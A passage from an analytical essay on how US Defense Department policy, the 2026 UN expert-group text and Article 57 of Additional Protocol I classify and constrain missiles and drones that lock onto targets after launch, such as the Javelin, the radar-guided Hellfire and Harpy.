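Few weapons used on land search like that, however. A Javelin locks on before launch, and a drone that loses track of a truck for two seconds has only a small patch of road to search. The cases at sea are a better guide to weapons that fly for a minute or more without a lock and then select a target without human input. The nearest equivalent on land is a radar-guided missile fired from behind a hill at a distant column of vehicles. It may have a detailed target profile, but it also has to pick out its target from more clutter than an anti-ship missile does over open water.

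The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor* has a parallel on land, where vehicles can use smoke to break a weapon's lock, as ships use chaff. If the weapon then searches again, the crew who saved themselves may have put the car behind in danger. On a busy road that car could be 10 metres away, whereas the next ship in the *Atlantic Conveyor* case was about a mile away.

Few cases on land have been recorded, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. A ship has a name, a flag, an owner and a crew list, and reporters were quoting the captain of the *Jag Vivek* within a day of the strike. A burned-out lorry on a contested road has none of these, and the unit that hit it may not know it was the wrong one. By contrast, when two American army vehicles were set on fire in 1991, other soldiers noticed at once and reported it by radio within minutes, while the helicopters were still overhead and the recorders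 were running.

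## How official definitions sort the two modes

Officials have to classify a weapon before anyone has fired it, and often before anyone has built it, whereas an investigator can sometimes work out after a strike whether a person chose the object that was hit. Officials can classify the weapon by how they expect people to use it or by what it can do, and these two tests may put the same missile in different categories. The United States goes mainly by intended use, while the governments discussing these weapons at the United Nations have moved towards capability. Neither draws the line at when the weapon locks on, although the American policy has a special rule for lock-on after launch.

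### What the Pentagon counts as semi-autonomous

The Pentagon issued the American policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

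Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous or semi-autonomous affects who has to approve it. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel has to approve it again before forces receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this senior review if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous, but it still needs testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

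The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and the department gives laser-guided munitions as an example. The directive therefore covers the radar-guided Hellfire but not the laser-guided one.

In 2023 the department also defined a "specific target group", which distinguishes choosing particular objects from choosing a kind of object. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. So a crew that picks out a convoy of four trucks has selected its targets, whereas a crew that tells a weapon to attack any truck of a certain model has not.

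### The sentence about the basket

A Javelin fits the semi-autonomous definition easily, because the gunner selects one vehicle and the software only follows it. The department added a separate sentence for missiles that search after launch. Under it, "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the seeker's acquisition basket contains only targets an operator has selected when the seeker switches on.

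Whether a launch passes the test therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. A crew does what the sentence requires if it fires a radar-guided Hellfire at a truck on an empty desert track seconds after measuring the truck's position. It probably doesn't if it fires the same missile towards a lorry park using a report that is several minutes old.

The department gives no figure for the probability. A crew could do everything possible to raise it and still have poor odds. In the invented town used earlier, the truck was alone in the circle only 68 per cent of the time, even when the report was 5 seconds old. A minimum would matter over many shots. If the chance that a basket held only the target were 99 per cent, a force firing 300 missiles would expect three of them to search a basket with something else in it. At 90 per cent, it would expect 30 to do so.

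The department probably doesn't mean that weapons should be fired only when nothing else is near, although that would be the surest way to maximize the probability. In its definition of "failure", it explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The department gives no number for those levels. It makes one of its under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist for particular weapons, but the directive doesn't include them.

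The glossary also doesn't define "acquisition basket" or "target". If "targets" means only things a force might want to attack, the crew's procedures wouldn't have to keep a bus out of the basket. The more sensible reading is anything the seeker might lock onto, which means the procedures have to account for the bus.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, criticized this part of the policy in a 2015 article, arguing that the missile's software makes the final selection. If the seeker finds three vehicles, the software selects one of them, whatever procedures the crew followed beforehand. On this view, a missile that looks for its target after launch selects and engages it in the sense the Pentagon uses for autonomous weapons, and the sentence about the basket only exempts the missile from senior review.

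Scharre and Horowitz defended the distinction in the same year. They had a stake in it, since Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive. They argued that people who fire a homing missile have a particular target in mind, and that tight limits on the seeker's search keep the missile on that target, whereas Harpy's operators have no particular target in mind.

Either side can be right about the same missile, depending on whether the missile's basket holds one vehicle or several. The sentence about the basket therefore draws the line in a reasonable place. But it sets no minimum probability, so a reviewer can't use it to show that a particular way of firing was on the wrong side.

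Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on procedures that crews may abandon under fire, as the Apache crews' choices in the 1995 mock battles suggest. Under the directive, commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. But a crew that fires on an older report to stay alive may not think of this as changing the weapon's category, and it is hard to say how old the report would have to be for the category to change.

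### A label for the plan

The definition depends on what people *intend* the weapon to engage, so a mistake in flight doesn't change the weapon's classification. A Javelin whose lock slips from a truck to an ambulance is still semi-autonomous. The department calls such a result an "unintended engagement".

The directive didn't exist when a Harpoon missile hit the *Jag Vivek* in 1988, but the Navy had picked one old hull and closed a large area of sea around it to merchant ships. The sentence about the basket describes procedures like these. An official applying today's policy would probably have called the shot semi-autonomous, even though the missile killed a man on a ship that nobody had selected. For an investigator, the label, like the weapon's design, is better evidence of a force's plans than of who chose the object in a particular strike.

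### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The sentence about lock-on after launch was already in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the department kept it in 2023, changing only "human operator" to "operator". Sari points out that the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't let software do the selecting.

The change to the definition of target selection matters more. In 2012 the department defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which is a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like recognition. A seeker that recognizes the reported truck among other vehicles has arguably identified it for engagement, though it hasn't decided that the truck should be attacked. Read this way, the new wording brings homing missiles closer to the autonomous category,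 and their exclusion depends on the sentence about the basket. The department may not have intended a substantive change.

The 2012 text also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage a target that an authorized person hadn't already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. The general definition still covers some of these cases, because a drone intended to search for new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. If the senior officials approve, the new text allows this behaviour, which the old rule required designers to prevent.

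That difference matters for the drones now flying in Ukraine. A drone that follows the truck its pilot marked would satisfy either version of the policy. If it loses the truck behind a barn and its software can target any similar vehicle instead, the 2012 rule would have counted against the design. Under the 2023 text, officials would have to decide whether people intended the software to find the same truck again or to find any truck.

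In 2012, the department required designers to make a weapon finish its attack within a timeframe that matched the operator's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. The same 2023 revision added that the attack must also stay within a geographic area that matches those intentions, which matters most for weapons that search for targets.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, still sets out the 2023 requirements as American policy. By July the definitions were under debate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating them rather than overhauling them. In any new version, the sentence about the basket would be the one to check for lock-on after launch. If the Pentagon dropped it and changed nothing else, officials would have to decide from the general definition whether a missile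 that searches for a reported truck is engaging a target its operator selected.

American documents differ on whether selecting a target is separate from identifying it. The US Air Force's 2026 targeting doctrine, which Sari quotes, describes targets of opportunity as those "identified too late or not selected for action in time" for the deliberate planning process. Here staff officers identify and select targets in separate steps. The 2023 directive, however, defines selection as identification. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years on the same problem.

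### "Identify" and "select" in Geneva

The diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and booby-traps. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014, and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

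The working description of an autonomous weapon has always listed a few "critical functions" that the machine performs without a person, but the list keeps changing, as Sari's history of the talks shows.

| Date | Functions in the text |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection *or* engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify *and/or* select, and engage |
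| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage, with an exclusion for specific targets that people determine |

Delegates care about these words because each one changes which missiles the text covers. If a weapon has to perform every function on the list, fewer weapons qualify. In 2025, delegations that wanted the stricter "and" relied on the group's 2019 conclusion, even though it uses "or".

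Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the debate. For a missile flying towards a truck, the word could mean detecting an object on the road, recognizing it as the truck the crew chose, or matching it to a stored target profile. It could also mean the earlier human work of building that profile, or the legal conclusion that the truck is a military objective. Almost any missile with a seeker identifies its target in the first sense, since it has to detect something before it can lock on, but no missile now in service can reach the legal conclusion.

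In September 2025 delegates considered a definition based on matching, in which the system scans an area for potential targets and compares a person or object with a profile. That would describe Harpy well, but also the first version of Brimstone and perhaps the radar-guided Hellfire. In December the group restored "identify" but left the definition out. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, warns that no part of it has reached consensus until the whole text has.

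"Select" is just as ambiguous. In a wide sense it covers the whole process of arriving at a target, including identification, and the group's Dutch chair took this view when he removed "identify" in May 2025. In a narrow sense it means only choosing among things already identified. When a radar missile finds five objects in its basket, its software may identify them by comparing each one with the profile, then select one in the narrow sense by applying a rule.

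In 2018, Britain offered a much stricter definition of selecting a target. It argued that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can detect a target from settings a person has entered but cannot detect and select one through its own reasoning. By that standard, it is doubtful that even Harpy selects its targets, because Harpy also compares signals with a library that people have loaded.

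The list of functions was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Yet the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* observes that negotiators have argued about the word "identify" for two years without settling what selecting a target consists of.

### Too wide or too narrow

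Delegations that prefer a narrow description worry that a broad one would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. A fire-and-forget missile detects a vehicle, follows it and hits it with no further help. If that counts as identifying, selecting and engaging a target, new rules meant for weapons like Harpy could also apply to thousands of ordinary anti-tank missiles.

The opposite worry is that a narrow description would be easy to evade. If "select" means only the final approval, a force could have software find and rank every target, then have a soldier press a button to approve each one. The system would not count as autonomous, however little the soldier knew about the targets. This is plausible, since the untrained French aircrew who checked a drone's proposals while flying did no better than guessing. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged governments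 to keep the description broad.

Sari proposes going back to "select and engage", with "select" in its wide sense, and asking which parts of the selection people did before activation and which they left to the machine. I find this more useful than another argument over "and" and "or". Under this approach, people chose the target of a missile sent after a reported truck, and the software has to find that truck, whereas for Harpy people chose a kind of radar and the software finds a particular one.

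The United States argued for excluding homing missiles from the definition of autonomous weapons in a working paper of 2 September 2025, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. As Sari quotes it, the paper describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can take every step needed to engage the target without an operator. Paragraph 20, on existing missiles, says that in a lock-on-after-launch attack the operator generally fires when he "anticipates" that the weapon will find the target he means to strike. The paper concludes that "it makes sense not to include" such missiles.

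The working paper sets a weaker test than the American directive because it relies on what the operator expects, rather than on procedures that can be written down, taught and inspected. A gunner firing into a lorry park may sincerely expect the missile to find the right lorry. The word "generally" also makes the statement a description of normal practice, so it gives no guidance on shots that depart from that practice. But the paper does identify what separates a homing missile from a hunting one, which is that the operator of a homing missile can normally point to the object he means to hit.

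### The exclusion for specific targets

The chair's text of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, covers any combination of weapons and other equipment that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator stepping in. Under a sub-paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have only determined a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets, beforehand. It does not count if the people behind the attack, from its planners to the crew, have themselves determined the "specific target or group of targets".

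The group added this exclusion in March 2026. It addresses the concern about homing missiles without mentioning locks, seekers or baskets. A Javelin gunner has determined the specific target, as has an Apache crew that fires at one reported truck, but Harpy's operators have determined only the characteristics of a target.

But "group of targets" was so loose that a force might claim that all the tanks in a valley were a group, and that it had therefore determined its targets by drawing a line around the valley. At the final session, which began on 31 August, the chair suggested adding "specific" before "group". Panama, Colombia and the Red Cross preferred "group of specific targets", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate. Bangladesh explained that a "specific group" might let the system find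 individual targets within a broader category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has determined each one.

Suppose a crew sees four army trucks driving together and sends a weapon after the convoy, and a bus then joins the back of the line. If the crew had determined a group of specific targets, the bus is clearly not one of them, but if they had determined a specific group, someone could argue that the group is the convoy, which now includes the bus. Spain and South Korea thought a second "specific" added little.

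Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of the target "degrades" the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and New Zealand supported the idea. A crew may have chosen one specific truck at launch, but if the missile switches on its seeker several minutes later, that choice may no longer determine which vehicle it hits. Brazil's proposal would have made the exclusion depend on whether the choice still does, much as the American sentence depends on what is in the basket when the seeker activates.

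### The understanding of September 2026

Shortly before the group adopted its final report, the chair recorded how the group had understood the description, by then paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people give the system a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion doesn't apply. This is very close to the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group, and both give a formation as an example.

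The two texts also differ sharply on whether a system's intended purpose matters. The chair said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies regardless of the designers' purpose or the system's primary function. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria and had not adopted them. Ireland had opposed adding the word "design" because it saw a loophole. A manufacturer could say that it had designed a drone to follow marked vehicles, even though the drone could also hunt for unmarked ones.

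Under the American directive, by contrast, a weapon's category depends on its intended use. An American official could therefore call the SPICE-250 bomb semi-autonomous if the air force using it forbids substitute targets, even though the bomb's software may still be able to find one.

The UN description is less clear about that bomb. The bomb's ability to search suggests that the description covers it. But the exclusion applies *when* personnel determine the specific target, which suggests that the same bomb could be covered in one attack and excluded in another. The chair said only that the parts of the sub-paragraph belong together and that governments should read them consistently. New Zealand wanted the exclusion read narrowly, so that nobody could treat such weapons or uses as exempt from other safeguards.

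The chair did not mention time or distance when he recorded the understanding, so Ireland's problem remains for missiles that fly for a long time after the crew last saw the target.

### Four weapons under both definitions

The table applies the 2023 directive, and the UN description as the chair explained it in September 2026, to four attacks.

| Weapon and attack | American directive | UN description | What could change the answer |
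|---|---|---|---|
| Lock before launch: a Javelin fired at a vehicle in the gunner's sight | Semi-autonomous | Excluded, because the gunner determines the target | Hardly anything; if the lock slips, the label stays the same |
| Lock after launch: a radar-guided Hellfire fired at a reported vehicle | Semi-autonomous, if procedures maximize the chance that only that vehicle is in the basket | Probably excluded, because the crew determined the vehicle | The crew would accept any vehicle of that type |
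| A video-guided drone that its pilot locks onto a truck in flight | Semi-autonomous; probably outside the directive if the pilot steers by hand until impact | Excluded, because the pilot determines the target | The drone can search for a target of its own if the link fails |
| Harpy, sent to search an area for a type of radar | Autonomous | Included, because people determined only a kind of target | Operators send it after one radar they have already located |

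Each definition puts the Javelin and the drone in the same category, although the Javelin locks on before launch and the drone locks on in flight. Each also separates the radar-guided Hellfire from the Harpy, although both lock on after launch. Both definitions therefore depend more on how the target is chosen than on when the weapon locks on.

The Hellfire is the hardest to classify. An old report makes it less likely to meet the directive's test, because the basket is more likely to contain other vehicles. Under the UN description, the report's age may make no difference, since the crew did determine one specific truck. The weapon would still fall outside the description even if its seeker searched a crowded town for that truck with little chance of picking the right one. The directive handles this case better, even though it sets no numerical threshold.

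For the drone, the UN description may be stricter than the directive. Suppose the pilot marks a truck, but the software could also find and attack targets by itself. The directive would require senior review if the force intended to use that mode. If the force kept the mode switched off and never meant to use it, an official could treat the drone as semi-autonomous. The UN description is based on capability, so it might still class the drone as autonomous.

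If Harpy's operators send it only after a radar they have already located, they could say that they have determined a specific target, and the attack might then fall under the UN exclusion. An American official would still have to send such a weapon to senior review, because it also has a mode intended for choosing among radars that its operators have never located.

### What governments have agreed so far

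The chair later told the committee preparing the treaty's next conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September (United Nations, 2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that 128 countries reached the agreement on Saturday. The dates may both be right, because on Friday the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. AFP also reported that the text was not yet public.

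The report contains elements that a future agreement might use, but it is not a treaty. Turkey put on record that it saw the description of these weapons as "descriptive", and that the elements create no new legal obligations. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. Other governments want it to lead to one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 belong to the convention, just over half of its members.

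The convention's members hold their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. In another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that the draft report recommended that members endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The group's present mandate leaves open what kind of instrument the elements might become. The UN description binds nobody until governments settle that, but Pentagon officials already have to apply their own description whenever they decide which new missiles need senior review.

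## What the duty to verify a target requires of each mode

The UN description of autonomous weapons is not yet binding, but people who fire missiles of any category in a war between states already owe legal duties to civilians. Many of these duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article doesn't mention seekers or locks, so lawyers have to work out how it applies to a weapon that finds its target after launch.

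### What Article 57 requires

Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The rule of proportionality also forbids them to launch the attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

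An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, but a farmer's truck can be a military objective while it carries rockets and stop being one once it has delivered them, so its status may change while a missile is in flight.

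Most countries, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, also applies to countries outside the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches each of these duties with a customary rule. Sari notes that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also tells attackers to confirm that they are about to strike the intended target.

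When governments negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically fulfil these duties. The British military manual now applies them to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A Javelin gunner who can choose between two vehicles, or decline to fire, has that discretion.

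"Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations, including the danger to soldiers who go closer to look. An early draft would have required attackers to ensure that their targets were military. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on a duty to make the effort. A gunner who checks everything he can and still hits a bus hasn't necessarily broken the rule, but one who fires without looking may have broken it even if he hits a truck full of ammunition.

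States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. In the earlier example of an invented town, a missile searching on a 5-second-old report picked the right truck 83 per cent of the time. If the other vehicles were civilian, an 83 per cent chance would meet the Norwegian standard but perhaps not the French one. With a 30-second-old report, the missile picked the right truck 7 per cent of the time, and a crew who knew those odds couldn't meet any of these standards.

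### Four tasks in one duty

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Suppose a drone crew thinks a truck is carrying rockets. They have to gather information about it, perhaps by watching where it loaded, and judge how reliable that information is. They have to decide whether the law allows them to attack the truck. They also have to confirm that the particular truck they are about to strike is the one they checked.

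In the Apache attack of 1991, nobody confirmed that the vehicles in the gunner's sight were the ones the ground commander had approved. Article 57 protects civilians rather than an attacker's own side, but the check it requires is much the same.

Sari argues that the duty attaches to the particular object the weapon will strike, not just to the type of object. The treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked". Even if every rocket launcher is a military objective, somebody still has to find out whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or something else, such as the ice-cream van in Sari's Lieber Institute article.

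Norway's military manual requires attackers to locate "the right person", and to identify him again if they lose sight of him. In an appeal over attacks on Sarajevo, international judges did not accept that the zone in which an attack took place made it lawful, and looked at who had been targeted in each incident. Neither the manual nor the judgment settles what to do about a weapon that picks its own target, but both make it harder to argue that an area and a description are enough to verify one.

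Suppose that operators send Harpy to search a valley for a type of radar. Before launch they can decide that such radars are military objectives, but they can't confirm which one Harpy will strike. Sari concludes that they can't complete the duty to verify at launch. The duty continues until Harpy fixes on a radar, and Harpy's software has to do the remaining verification.

### Who does each task

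The table applies the four tasks to four attacks. The Javelin, the Hellfire and the video-guided missile target one truck, while Harpy targets any radar of a certain type.

| Task | Lock before launch: Javelin | Lock after launch by the seeker's search: radar-guided Hellfire | Lock after launch by an operator: missile with live video | Attack on a class: Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The gunner and his commander | The crew or a spotter before launch; the seeker during its search | A spotter before launch; the operator during the flight | Intelligence staff for the type of radar; the seeker for each signal |
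| Judging its reliability | The gunner and his commander | The crew before launch; the software in flight | The operator, using newer and closer pictures | People set how close a match must be; the software scores each signal |
| Classifying the target in law | People, for this truck | People, for the reported truck | People, for the truck on the screen | People, for the type of radar only |
| Fixing on the individual object | The gunner, when he accepts the lock | The crew choose the truck; the seeker settles which vehicle the missile hits | The operator, when he locks on | The software |

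Sari thinks people can complete all four tasks before launch if they fire a missile at a single target they have already chosen. That is convincing for a Javelin, and for a radar-guided Hellfire fired at the only vehicle on a desert track. It is less convincing for a Hellfire fired at one lorry in a lorry park. The missile will hit whichever lorry its seeker selects, and nobody has confirmed before launch that this will be the lorry the crew chose.

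Unlike Harpy's operators, this crew may never have meant to accept any member of a class as a target. They want one particular lorry and relied on an old report when they fired.

Sari says that tracking keeps an identification valid between detection and strike. Even with a Javelin, only the missile's tracking software does this during flight. On that reasoning, armies had delegated a small part of verification to machines long before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons.

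A drone that loses sight of a truck behind a barn is a harder case. If attackers have to identify a person again after losing sight of him, they should arguably do the same for a truck. An operator who still has live video can check whether the vehicle that comes out is the same one. Once the link has failed, only the software can check, and it may have little to compare except shape and heat.

### Checking every possible strike in advance

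The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot leave even part of that assessment to software. Since nobody has to intervene after activating an autonomous weapon, people must complete the assessment before they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It points to a treaty on mines that applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, rather than when somebody sets it off.

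Harpy's operators would have to ensure that any strike it could carry out would be lawful, whichever radar triggered it and wherever and whenever it happened during the search. They would also have to allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits. It wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC repeated its calls for that ban and the limit on targets in a later working paper.

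Under the ICRC's approach, using such a weapon against a particular model of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or doesn't know what else could trigger it. But the paper doesn't cover weapons whose only relevant autonomy is locking onto "pre-defined" targets, so the ICRC and Sari have little to disagree about when a gunner fires a Javelin.

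Sari objects that technical and legal work are hard to separate. Software that compares a signal with a library gathers information and assesses its reliability, and both are parts of the duty to verify. The ICRC could reply that a forensic laboratory also gathers facts for a court without deciding the case. But a court can question the laboratory's result before ruling, whereas nobody reviews Harpy's match before the weapon strikes.

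Sari also objects that at launch there is no individual object to verify. The ICRC reasonably replies that if people know everything a weapon could strike is a lawful target, they have also checked whichever object it does strike. Users of the deep-water CAPTOR mine could be fairly confident that anything that might trigger it would be a lawful target, but users who sent a weapon to look for army trucks on a public road could not.

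In the Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. The ICRC says attackers must keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, somebody or something must collect information while the weapon searches, and Sari says it must be the machine. That is true of a weapon without a link. But the ICRC also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off, and a supervisor with a link could check what the weapon was about to strike.

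Sari concludes that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC wants to ban only some of them. If only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can assess an object before the weapon has picked it, then nobody could use such a weapon lawfully. Article 57 weakens this argument because it requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target, which doesn't always mean completing all four tasks. Operators who know that a search area contains only enemy radars and no civilians may have done enough, even if they never learn which radar Harpy hit.

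A force can't use this reasoning to excuse a weapon that makes checking impossible. According to the ICRC, the precautions that count include those the attacker could have taken with a different weapon.

### Leaving the assessment to the software

If operators can't check the individual target, perhaps the weapon has to do it. Sari quotes William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, as saying in his book *AI Warfare and the Law* that the system itself must "of necessity" make the legal determinations when it decides what to attack and nobody could ensure compliance beforehand. Boothby also reads Article 57 as "agnostic" about whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. In *Bill Boothby on his new book “AI Warfare and the Law”*, however, Boothby (2025) says he doesn't claim to have identified every capability that AI would need for acceptable military use.

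But if neither the operators nor the software can verify a target, the operators should not launch the attack. In other writing that Sari also cites, Boothby says commanders should send a crewed aircraft if it can verify a target and an autonomous one can't. In 2016 he expected that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous attack decisions would probably be lawful only in unusual places without civilians. In practice that is close to the limit the ICRC wants, although he and the ICRC disagree about whether a machine may make the assessment.

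Under the Protocol's rule on doubt, attackers who are unsure whether an object normally used by civilians is civilian must presume that it is. Some lawyers argue that only people can apply this rule. Sari replies that software can apply it by not attacking when its confidence in a match falls below a set level.

However, the chance that a target is lawful depends on the traffic as well as the confidence score, as in the invented search for rocket launchers. A threshold that is high enough in a desert could therefore be far too low in a town. Sari treats the choice of threshold as a question about the quality of the programming, not a reason to exclude software. That is reasonable, but people would still have to test the software in surroundings like those of the attack and set the threshold accordingly.

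### Weighing harm before anyone knows the target

A Javelin gunner firing at a moving truck can see what is near it, and has to allow for what might come near it in the next few seconds. A crew firing a radar-guided missile at the truck has to consider a larger area, because the truck may be in an empty field or outside a school by the time the seeker starts to search. An operator with live video can look again during the flight.

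Sari argues that the proportionality rule doesn't apply to a Harpy attack until the weapon has picked a radar, because nobody can weigh the harm from striking an unknown one. This is questionable because the rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations about several possible strikes at once.

Suppose there are ten enemy radars in the search area. Nine are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. If Harpy is equally likely to attack any of them, the expected number of civilian deaths is 2. A commander might think 2 deaths acceptable for destroying a radar, but not 20, and he would launch if he looked only at the average. Under the ICRC's approach, he could not launch until he redrew the search area to leave out the clinic, because one of the possible strikes is unlawful.

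On Sari's approach, a person or a machine must weigh the harm once Harpy has picked the radar beside the clinic. Harpy's seeker detects only radio waves, so it can't detect the clinic. Sari describes three ways to deal with such problems. The weapon could send its information to a person for a decision, which would slow the attack. Software could weigh the harm, but Sari thinks it can't yet make such judgements. Or the weapon could break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk, which would limit its military use. To do this, a weapon like Harpy would need another sensor or a stored map of places to avoid.

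The ICRC accepts that commanders who attack radars as part of an operation against an entire air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of that operation. Article 57 also requires attackers who could gain a similar advantage from several targets to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A seeker that follows a simple rule, such as picking the nearest object, does not factor in that danger.

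### Cancelling an attack after launch

Whether anyone can cancel an attack depends on what they can learn after launch and whether they can still control the weapon.

| Attack | Who might notice a change after launch | Whether anyone can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin | The gunner, if he keeps watching | No |
| Radar-guided missile without a data link | The crew or another observer | No |
| Missile or drone with live video | The operator | Yes, until shortly before impact, if the weapon accepts an abort command |
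| Drone whose link has failed | Perhaps somebody watching from another drone | No |
| Harpy | Perhaps an observer near the radar | Published accounts describe only an automatic abort if the radar stops transmitting |

Harpy's automatic abort is a poor substitute for a person's decision to cancel, because it is triggered only when the target radar stops transmitting. Harpy would continue its attack even if there were a clinic beside the radar or an ambulance stopped there, as long as the radar kept transmitting.

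The duty to cancel an attack lasts until the strike, but it requires only what is feasible, so fire-and-forget weapons are compatible with it. Suppose an ambulance pulls up beside the truck five seconds after a Javelin gunner fires. He doesn't break the rule, because he can't stop the missile. If he saw the ambulance approaching before he fired, however, he had to take it into account. Sari says the duty to verify runs until the engagement begins, which for a Javelin is most naturally the moment of launch, so that duty creates little difficulty either.

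Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. With the Akeron MP, a gunner can fire and leave, or stay and watch the video. If people may walk past the truck and the gunner is safe behind a ridge, the rule favours staying so that he can abort. If enemy shells are landing around him, staying may not be feasible. The ICRC's argument about choosing a different weapon concerns autonomous weapons, but its reasoning should apply here too.

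Armies have used fire-and-forget missiles for decades, and governments at the UN have been careful not to restrict them by accident. This is good evidence that states don't read Article 57 as requiring control until impact, but weaker evidence about a missile that flies for several minutes before its seeker switches on. If the engagement begins at launch, the crew's duty to verify ends before the seeker has fixed on any vehicle. If it begins when the seeker picks a vehicle, the duty continues during the flight, but the crew can no longer carry it out.

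Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and these missiles raise a similar problem. Whatever the answer, a crew without a data link has to take its precautions before firing. It can get a newer position, wait for the truck to leave the lorry park, or use a weapon that lets a person see what it has locked onto.
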